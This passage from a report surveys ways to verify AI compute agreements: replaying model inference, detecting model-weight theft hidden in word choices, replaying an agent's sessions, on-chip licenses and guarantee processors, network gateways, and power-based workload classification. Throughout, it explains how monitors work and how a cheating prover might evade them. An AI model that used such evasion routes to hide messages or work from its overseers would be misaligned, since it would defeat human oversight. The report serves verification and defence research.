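Special software can remove these differences if both sides use the same hardware and programs. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to work even when they don't. The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in a single pass, instead of generating a new answer, and computes which token the seed should have selected at each position given the recorded text before it. A mismatch therefore affects only its own position. Processing a finished text is also often three to five times faster than generating it.

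The method relies on a common way of choosing tokens. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each candidate, adds it to the model's score, and takes the candidate with the highest sum. (It first multiplies the random number by a setting called temperature, which is 1 in this invented example.)

| Next token | Score from the model | Random number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
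| falls | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 |
| drops | 4.20 | 0.88 | 5.08 |
| rises | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The verifier expects "falls". If the record contains "drops", the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "rises", the gap is 2.60, which suggests that the prover used another model, other settings or another seed, or changed the text. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for runs it knows were recorded honestly.

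Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. For each model, they compared unaltered runs on two types of Nvidia chip with runs they had altered. When the prover and verifier used the same seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected a model with weights compressed to four bits within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

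Mixed hardware weakened the check for the largest model. When honest runs could come from either type of chip, the standard test could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although it could when both sides used the same setup. A verifier would therefore benefit from owning the same chips as the prover, as it would for re-running training. Other ways of combining the gaps also helped.

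A variant, Activation-DiFR, has the prover save a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model writes. It detected the four-bit model after two tokens. However, a prover could write any text, run it through the correct model, and save genuine fingerprints. The variant can therefore show that the prover ran the correct model on the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Both methods are software demonstrations with published code that works with vLLM, a widely used inference program. Karvonen and colleagues also tried spot checks on companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for answers without randomness, so they didn't need a seed. A dishonest company could pass these checks by using the correct model only for such requests.

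The verifier needs the model's weights, so the secrecy problem returns. A trusted cluster looks like a more practical solution than zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. The proofs could work in principle, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer.

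### Hidden messages in honest-looking answers

Small numerical differences also give a cheat room to hide information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a company's inference server and could steal the weights by encoding them in the choice of words in ordinary answers. A prover could get the results of undeclared work out of a monitored data center the same way. Cankaya and colleagues' design for hashing network traffic relies on later replay to limit this.

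Rinberg and colleagues propose a system in which a gateway logs every prompt and answer with its seed, model version and code version. A separate server re-runs a random sample, and the company's security team investigates large differences. An attacker can send information only by choosing among tokens that the check accepts. The choice carries two bits at a position where the check accepts four tokens, and none where it accepts only one.

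In the experiments, about 2 percent of positions were open in this way. If each open position allows two tokens, a 1,000-token answer could carry about 20 bits, which is less than three letters of plain text. An attacker who found prompts with more open positions could send more.

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent. By the paper's estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is unclear, because the abstract gives it as below 1 in 100 and the list of contributions gives it as 1 in 10,000. With millions of tokens a day, that gap makes a big difference to how many false alarms people have to investigate.

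They also do not settle how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm, given that an attacker may spread the message over many users or machines. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same threat with statistical tests that remain valid however long monitoring continues.

The scoring has been demonstrated in software, but the full system, with its gateway and separate server, is only a design. The design assumes that the attacker can't alter the log, predict which answers the server will re-run, or send data by another route. A company protecting itself from an intruder can reasonably aim to meet these conditions. Under a treaty, the company or its government may be the one cheating, so the verifier would need independent evidence that the log is complete and accurate.

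### Replaying an agent's session

Karvonen et al. and Rinberg et al. tested chat answers. A research agent's session also contains tool results, such as a downloaded file or a program's error message, which the agent's model reads as part of its input. The verifier can therefore check what the model wrote next without using the tool again, as long as the record contains the exact result the model read.

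The example below is an invented session on the cluster from the first section.

| Step | What happens | Can the verifier replay it? | What the prover must record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads last night's results and writes a plan for an experiment | Yes | The full input and output, seed, settings and model version |
| 2 | It downloads a dataset from a public website | No, because the website may change | A copy of the file, with its hash and the time |
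| 3 | It reads a sample of the dataset and writes a training program | Yes | The same as in step 1, including the sample |
| 4 | The program trains a small model on eight chips for an hour | Yes, within a tolerance | A training transcript, with the program, data, seed and checkpoints |
| 5 | The agent asks the cluster's scheduling system how many chips are free for a larger test | No, because the answer was true only at that moment | The question and the exact answer |

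Steps 1 and 3 take little compute to check. If the training program is 600 tokens long, the verifier should expect about 12 mismatches from rounding, nearly all of them with small gaps. Step 4 took eight chip-hours, but with a checkpoint every six minutes, re-running one segment would take 0.8 chip-hours. If the experiment used reinforcement learning, Choi and colleagues' defenses against a forged transcript would not fully apply.

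The steps that the verifier can't replay matter because the others depend on them. Suppose the dataset in step 2 was forbidden, and the prover later replaces it in the record with a harmless one. Replaying step 3 would probably expose the change, because the agent read a sample of the original before writing the program. If the agent had seen only the file's name, step 3 would look normal. The verifier would then have to re-run part of step 4 or compare the file with a hash recorded when it was downloaded.

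Replay can't detect a tool result that was already false when the agent read it. If the prover alters the scheduling system's answer in step 5 before passing it on, the replay gives the model the same false answer, and every token matches. To detect this, the verifier needs a separate record from the scheduling system or from the network between it and the agent.

If the agent uses another company's model, the prover doesn't have the weights, and the verifier can replay steps 1 and 3 only if that company takes part. Even then, the complete procedure is still only a proposal, though researchers have demonstrated its checks separately on chat answers and small training runs.

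## Verification functions built into AI chips

Replay can expose a false record only if the prover could not tamper with the evidence beforehand, and several designs rely on the chip to prevent tampering. Shavit's logging firmware needed a permanent identity number on each chip, secure boot and a well-protected secret key. From 2024, researchers proposed using the same parts for functions besides logging weights. A chip might stop working without a valid license, prove roughly where it is, or sign a statement about the size of a training run. These functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and they can be built into the chip or attached to it.

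### Licenses and limits on connections

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. The report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and software and, where the rules require it, a current license for that particular chip. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

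The license is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. It lets the regulator act against owners who obtained a chip illegally or refuse a required check. In the report, the checks rely on trusted execution environments (sealed areas of a processor), which could confirm how much computation or which dataset a training run used.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version, in which a firmware update adds the license check to existing chips. This could take less than a year if the chips have certain common security features. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne add that a regulator could withhold renewal of a license until auditors had received evidence of compliance.

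Firmware is vulnerable to physical attack, however. An attacker can disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, causing the chip to accept unsigned firmware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across future chips, each checking the license separately.

The 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposes another mechanism, Fixed Set, which limits how many chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar function based on encryption, where only chips in an approved group can decrypt each other's data. Such a limit would hinder large training runs, which need thousands of connected chips. But the research agent's experiments described in the first section used at most 32 chips each, so the limit would have to be very low to affect them. All these designs for AI chips are only proposals,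 although manufacturers already use hardware licenses in some commercial products.

### Checking where a chip is

In 2024, Brass and Aarne examined location verification for AI chips. In the basic method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it and send it back. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of at most 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 600 kilometers of the landmark.

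Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data center in Singapore and smugglers take it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away. A landmark in Singapore would then have to wait at least 30 milliseconds for the chip's reply. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key and has a computer in Singapore reply instead.

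According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), accurate location reports could help governments target export controls better and make it easier for owners to show that they have not passed chips on. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that location checks of any kind depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards, as Shavit's inspections do.

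The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has been considering since May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips before export. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports a deadline of 180 days after the law takes effect, while an August 2025 amendment on the House Rules Committee's website allows a year. An earlier draft on the same website, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow verification by on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, or timed messages through a landmark, so exporters could comply without adding any new function to the chip.

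Nvidia has said that it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area), and does not ban either. The group also argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips, because the government would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling.

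The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after a Super Micro Computer co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Legis1 reported a 42–0 vote. The bill had not become law by mid-July. *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, cited unnamed sources who expected the Senate's annual defense policy bill to include it. If passed, it would help the government locate exported chips but not determine what they are computing.

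### What chips on sale can attest

Nvidia's confidential computing and device attestation are in production, mainly to protect customers' data and models. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed them in April 2025, confidential computing was an early-access feature that worked within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

In January 2026 Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026) describes it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, with encryption on every internal connection. Covering the whole rack removes an important practical obstacle, because large training runs don't fit in one server. According to the news site HotHardware, Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in August.

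However, attestation only shows that a genuine chip started with certain firmware and software. A job that trains a permitted medical model and a job that trains a forbidden model can both use the same chips, firmware and copy of PyTorch, a common program for training. Their attestations would look the same, because the jobs differ only in the code and data that the prover loads later.

Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on records that cover code and data loaded after startup. In EQTY's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software present at startup, and a temporary key then signs all code and data that follow. An auditor with the complete logs can check what the prover (the party being verified) ran, but the logs may reveal trade secrets. The prover can still run undeclared jobs without this software.

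Confidential computing can make verification harder. It hides a job from outsiders, including inspectors, and the version that Petrie and Aarne reviewed also prevents other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly. Nvidia might have to change this before anyone could attach a monitoring device that relies on that access.

### A second processor to guard the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would seal such a monitoring device in an enclosure with the AI chip. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple. An early description, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), sets two conditions: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

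ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of the design, which begins with an overview by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The monitoring device is a small computer called the guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend developing, a training job would go like this:

1. The developer declares which chips will exchange data. The guarantee processors share encryption keys so that only those chips can read the data.
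2. All data and instructions for an AI chip pass through its guarantee processor, or through a buffer that the processor can read. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock.
3. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, such as the multiplication of two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result and compares.
4. The guarantee processors assemble the declared operations into a graph of how each result came about, and check the graph against the rules.
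5. They sign a certificate that the job complied, for example that it used less than a certain number of FLOP. If the parties have agreed on enforcement, they can also block a job that breaks the rules.

The guarantee processor should be simple and open-source so that a suspicious state can examine it, which would be much harder with a whole AI chip. Ideally, it would have about as much computing power as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to recheck that unit's work.

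A verification function's position determines how much data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighboring chips, and 128 over its connection to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take 11 percent of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3 percent for the traffic with neighboring chips, and 0.5 percent for the network traffic.

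The network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, may be the most promising place for verification functions. A company other than the chipmaker can supply it, as Amazon already does for its Nvidia racks. But the direct connections between neighboring chips bypass the card, so it would miss some of the traffic. The card can also read the chip's memory, but a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify what it reads.

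### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work out one check in detail, a count of all the FLOP that contributed to a result. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work has influenced its data. It sends the log along with any data, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each chip. With two chips, A and B, it works like this:

| Step | Log at A | Log at B |
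|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000. If the chips kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

A prover could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips, and reloading the model as ordinary data. To prevent this, the system could accept outside data only if an auditor has checked its origin or its hash is already several months old. If each run must stop at 10^26 FLOP and outside data must be three months old, the prover would need ten runs to reach 10^27 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take at least 30 months, but ten runs have only nine three-month gaps between them, so the minimum is 27 months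 plus training time.

### The enclosure and the rules

The guarantee processor is useful only if the owner can't disconnect it or feed it false signals. Checks on past work require only that tampering leave traces inspectors can find. A promise about future work needs stronger protection, because the owner could otherwise break the enclosure openly and continue without the guarantee processor.

A stronger enclosure could have walls containing a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. The system would then erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage from charged capacitors. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off.

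Such an enclosure is difficult to build because it has to be cooled, and a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. One enclosure around a whole rack would probably be quicker to develop than one for each chip, but it would hold more chips, so someone would be more likely to have to open it for repairs.

Several parties can control the rules together. A guarantee processor might accept an update only if three out of five named states have signed it, with a larger majority for more fundamental changes. To stop owners from keeping old rules, the chip would need a new license every few months, and each license would specify the oldest permitted version of the rules. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay but create more work for operators.

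States may worry that a majority could use this system to shut down their chips. They could agree on a minimal set of rules that always lets the chips run at reduced speed and that no later vote can revoke. But nobody could repair a security flaw in these rules without the chip owner's cooperation.

### Prototypes and timetable

FlexHEG as a whole is only a design, but several groups have built parts that it could use. The most mature parts are enclosures for small cryptographic processors, which are in production. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers did break an older one from IBM. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

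TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that it says prevent even nanometer-scale modifications to a chip. This claim comes from a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, not a test result. In a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, the speakers described putting a common detonator in the modified heatsink of an AI chip and reported that it could effectively destroy the hardware. Their demonstration counts as a hardware prototype of the response to tampering, but an enclosure must also detect the tampering in time and avoid false alarms.

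Radio-based tamper detection exists as a prototype for ordinary computers. A transmitter inside the case measures how radio waves reflect, and the pattern changes when someone inserts a tool. According to Petrie and Aarne, the prototype they reviewed had only been tested with metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) notes that a determined attacker might also build a copy of the computer and practice on it. The paper combines the radio with a surface that can change how the waves reflect.

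Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that developing the language and checks for declared operations would take about 20 more. They also mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. There appears to be no published test of a guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure working together on an AI chip.

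FlexHEG's proponents wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that building it into all leading chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the replacement would have taken until about the end of 2028 at the earliest. Attaching the parts to existing hardware could take two to four years and cost $10 million to $100 million if it turns out to be straightforward.

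CNAS estimated that its simpler security module would take leading firms 18 months to four years of work. It suggested starting with firmware licenses, then making tampering evident, and only later trying to make chips tamper-proof.

### Chips that two rivals can trust

The United States and China would both have to trust the guarantee processors in each other's data centers, and each might suspect that the other had built in a back door. Shavit's proposal doesn't cover supply-chain attacks, though he recommended open-source security hardware so that a verifier could examine its design. The verifier still couldn't tell from the design whether the factory had followed it.

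*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check a chip from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite several attacks from the survey. A supplier could hide a function in a circuit design it sells to the chipmaker. A factory could change the impurities that control how transistors behave, without changing the visible wiring. Someone could swap one piece of silicon for another when the chip is packaged. A software update can't repair any of these after the chip is in use.

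Ilhan and colleagues propose several overlapping checks, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do the most harm. Neutral organizations could carry out the checks so manufacturers wouldn't have to reveal their secrets to competitors.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one processor would not be enough to falsify a result. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. However, either bloc could disable the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor produce a different output. Duplication would also raise the cost, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price.

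Aarne and Petrie propose placing cameras and inspectors from each bloc in the factories and running detailed tests on a random sample of about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 224 altered devices, as many chips as the research agent uses in the example cluster, the chance falls to 20 percent. The tests would also have to detect the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not simply order the batch it had altered.

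These measures would make large-scale cheating much harder, but an attacker who wants to steal a model may need only one compromised device. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by designing a network monitor that never requires the two sides to trust the same processor.

### What a chip can show about a research agent

If every chip in the example cluster had a reliable guarantee processor, the verifier could learn how many chips took part in each of the agent's experiments, which of them exchanged data, and how much computation they used. Petrie and Aarne hope that automated checks could also show whether a job trained a model, whether it used reinforcement learning, and how long a model's written reasoning was. They estimate that exploring these more sophisticated checks would take more than ten person-years.

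Such checks could enforce a ban on reinforcement learning above a certain size. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on research into a particular training method, because two experiments with different aims can consist of almost the same operations. The aim is in the agent's plan, which the chip processes like any other text.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model on the prover's own secure hardware could check the logs for disguised jobs without revealing the details to the verifier. The model might also read the agent's plans, if the rules required the prover to supply them. But a prover that can test the model in private can keep changing a forbidden job until it passes. The agent may also use a model on another company's chips, or analyze results on ordinary processors that lack this monitoring.

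The FLOP count would have the advantage of adding up many small jobs. If signed logs stayed attached to the results, the agent's evening summary would include the total for all fifteen experiments and the agent's own inference. That total is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP at peak speed, two-thirds of it from the agent's inference. At that daily rate, the agent would take about 66 years to reach a limit of 10^26. It would reach a limit of 10^21 on its first day, but that limit would also stop the cluster's permitted training job after little more than an hour.

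Research results are also easy to separate from their logs. Petrie and Aarne would allow unexplained data into the system as long as the total stays small, because a trained model is too large to fit within that limit. But an experiment's result can be a single number, and a better training method can be a few lines of code. A prover could restart the chips, type in those lines, and begin again with almost no unexplained data counted.

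## Network taps and power meters outside the chip

The chips already running in data centers have no guarantee processor, and a software update can't add one. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of replacing them. By one count, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023, and the same number of H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the new chips turned out to have a flaw in their security hardware, the owners would probably have to replace them too.

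Several designers have therefore proposed verification equipment that sits outside the chip: network taps, which copy or hash the traffic on a cable, and meters that record how much power the chips draw. The owner could keep its existing chips, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust those chips. The added devices can also be much simpler than a cutting-edge AI chip, whose whole structure nobody can check without destroying it. According to Harack and colleagues, older factories could make the devices, and two rival states could supervise the production together.

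The drawback of taps and meters outside the chip is that the verifier has to infer what the chip was doing. Baker and colleagues expect significant margins of error and recommend the approach for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### The six layers

Taps and meters are two of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Each layer is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, including both the accuracy of declarations and the absence of hidden data centers. States could combine several layers so that a prover would have to defeat all of them.

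| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | The most detailed view of the work | Hard to secure, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
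| Analog sensors | Power draw and similar measurements, combined with replay of declared work | Fit existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Simple and ready to use | Fails if the few people involved are loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees tell the verifier | Simple, with precedents | Fails if employees can lie convincingly |
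| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Works without the prover's consent | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The layers are less independent than they appear in the list. Taps and sensors both need a secure place to analyze their data, so a flaw there could undermine both. The three human layers depend on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they warn that automated research could shrink these numbers. If a research agent runs a forbidden experiment, only one or two people might need to know its purpose.

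Outside devices have to be safe for both sides, because a tap could contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage. As with the guarantee processor, the proposed remedy is a simple, open-source design and close examination of a random sample of the devices. Baker and colleagues add that the prover could limit what the devices can transmit, and the verifier could seal them in enclosures that would reveal tampering.

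Fitting the devices to existing data centers is also difficult. In many systems, the connections between neighboring chips are proprietary or packaged together with the chips, so someone would have to redesign them before a tap could read all the traffic. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss part of the traffic. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

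### A data center that both sides control

Harack and colleagues combine network hardware with a shared data center where neither side can see the other's secrets. Their scheme works as follows:

1. Special network hardware in the prover's data center makes a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, to all traffic. Inspections and continuous monitoring ensure that the chips have no other network connection.
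2. The verifier receives the commitments, while the data stay with the prover.
3. The prover later takes the data, including code and model weights, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and run the verifier's tests, which can remain secret from the prover. Only the result leaves the building.

Baker and colleagues describe how two parties that distrust each other could run such a place. The verifier would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so the prover couldn't falsify the tests. The prover would control the outer room, block radio signals and cables, and check that nobody leaves with a storage device.

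In a second version of the scheme, existing chips produce the commitments using their confidential-computing functions. States could use both versions in parallel, so that a flaw in the chips would not affect the network hardware.

The time estimates are optimistic. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce and install off-chip devices in perhaps several months. In their summary table, they rate rules on data-center computing as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss, which means small sites need checking too. But they write that the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network version at scale are open questions. Their estimate of several months is therefore better read as the shortest plausible time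 for a simple device than as a timetable for the scheme, which exists only on paper.

### A gateway at the edge of the data center

The June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues specifies the network hardware in much more detail. It monitors only the cables between the data center and the outside world, not the connections between chips. This is meant to stop a prover from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A secret job could still run inside the data center, but its results would have to pass through the gateway to leave.

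Incoming traffic is normally encrypted, and the data center decrypts it at the edge. The gateway comes right after that point. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse. An outgoing packet, the small unit in which networks send data, goes through these steps:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover and the verifier have prepared a stock of random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
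2. The gateway cleans the packet. Network protocols leave some fields for the sender to fill in freely, and a prover could use them for hidden messages. The gateway overwrites these fields with the prepared numbers or with zeros, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.
3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets could also carry a message.
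4. It hashes the content of a group of packets.
5. The hash travels to the verifier through an optical fiber. A splitter, a passive part that divides the light, gives the prover a copy.

The splitter is for the prover, which can compute the same hash from its own data and confirm that nothing else went to the verifier. A second splitter lets the verifier check equipment that the prover controls. Each side can bring its own processors and monitor the other's. This avoids the last section's problem of making a chip that two rivals both trust, though both must still trust the physics of the glass splitters.

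### Opening a record

The verifier now has a growing list of hashes, and the prover has to keep the data behind them. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of a model's answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks this hash, the prover has to send both prompts and both answers to a protected facility. Computers there replay the work, rebuild the 150 packets, and check that they give the same hash.

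A cluster of 100,000 chips could produce 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year if the gateway hashed every packet separately, but the verifier needs to open only a small sample of them. If a prover misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching it, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* from the first section.

Random checks are much less likely to catch rare violations. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 3.2 million checks to get back to 96 percent. A day of an agent's research might produce only a few outgoing messages, so random checks across a large company's traffic would probably miss them.

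Cankaya and colleagues calculated the storage needed for the 100,000-chip cluster under deliberately wasteful assumptions, in which each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. The verifier would need 200 petabytes a year for hashes, and the prover would need 1,260 petabytes for the data. The prover's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Hashing packets in groups of 150 would cut the verifier's storage to about 1.3 petabytes a year, but each check would then require more replay.

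Larger groups also protect the prover's secrets. A hash can't be reversed, but a verifier could hash likely texts and look for a match. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. A verifier with one specialized chip could guess ordinary text of up to about seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

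### What could still get through

The cleaning removes most ways of hiding a message in the form of the traffic, but a prover could still hide one in the content, using the small freedom in word choice that Rinberg and colleagues measured. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 40 megabits per second could leave unnoticed in the worst case, with 200,000 chips generating text at full speed and the prover controlling every answer. That would be enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days.

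Software that gives exactly the same output on every run would nearly close this gap, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software for a large model. The other gaps they found are much narrower. These are too narrow for stealing a model, but even a thousand bits a day could be enough to carry the result of an experiment. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest, as a further check, measuring how much computing the chips do.

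The gateway also fails if the building has another way to communicate, such as a hidden radio or a signal in the power line. Preventing that takes guards and inspections, which the design assumes but does not cover. The gateway does not limit hidden messages going in.

The gateway was only a design when the paper appeared. The paper mentions a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times less than one typical link at the edge of a data center. The individual components are more developed. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trades precisely. A first demonstration would need one inference server, one gateway and one verification server. Cankaya and colleagues expect this hardware to cost little compared with the few months of engineering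 work.

### Telling training from inference

Power meters also give the verifier evidence about what the data center is doing, because training and inference use chips differently. Both run text through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw dips. When many chips train one model together, they also exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals.

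Workload classification uses such patterns to infer what kind of work a chip is doing. Data-center operators were interested in it first, because it could help them use their machines efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides measurements from 3,430 jobs on a university cluster, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Using one minute of data from the middle of a job, the best program correctly identified the type of neural network, out of 26, in 93.0 percent of cases. With data from the first minute, the best result was 83.2 percent, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data. Every job was AI training and nobody was trying to hide anything, so these results don't show that the measurements could catch someone who was cheating.

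In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the method against people trying to hide training. They recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its server, across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not training.

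Over five rounds, they then invented new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the disguises it had missed. To estimate how well it would detect a new kind of disguise, they left one of the 20 families of disguise out of its training and tested it on that family. It detected 95.2 percent on average, excluding disguises made by someone who could examine an earlier version of the classifier. It detected only 43 to 87 percent of those. When disguised training ran on several chips at once, it detected at least 99.6 percent, because the traffic between the chips gives additional clues. This favors the verifier, because large runs need many chips.

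Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large cluster. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows that contained no training. In the example cluster, 320 chips generate synthetic text all day, so at that rate about ten of them would be wrongly flagged in any half minute. The verifier could wait until a chip is flagged repeatedly, but this won't help if a particular non-training job always resembles training.

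A more basic weakness is that the readings come from the chip's own counters, which the owner can forge, as Monfared and colleagues pointed out. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission, and secure boot for the monitoring software. These requirements make the verifier depend on the chip's security features again.

### A meter on the power cable

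In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid the counters by clamping a current probe around the cables that power an Nvidia H200 chip. The verifier would own the probe, which takes 10 million readings a second, compared with one for the counters. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering training and inference with 17 open models and 25 other conditions, such as an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data.

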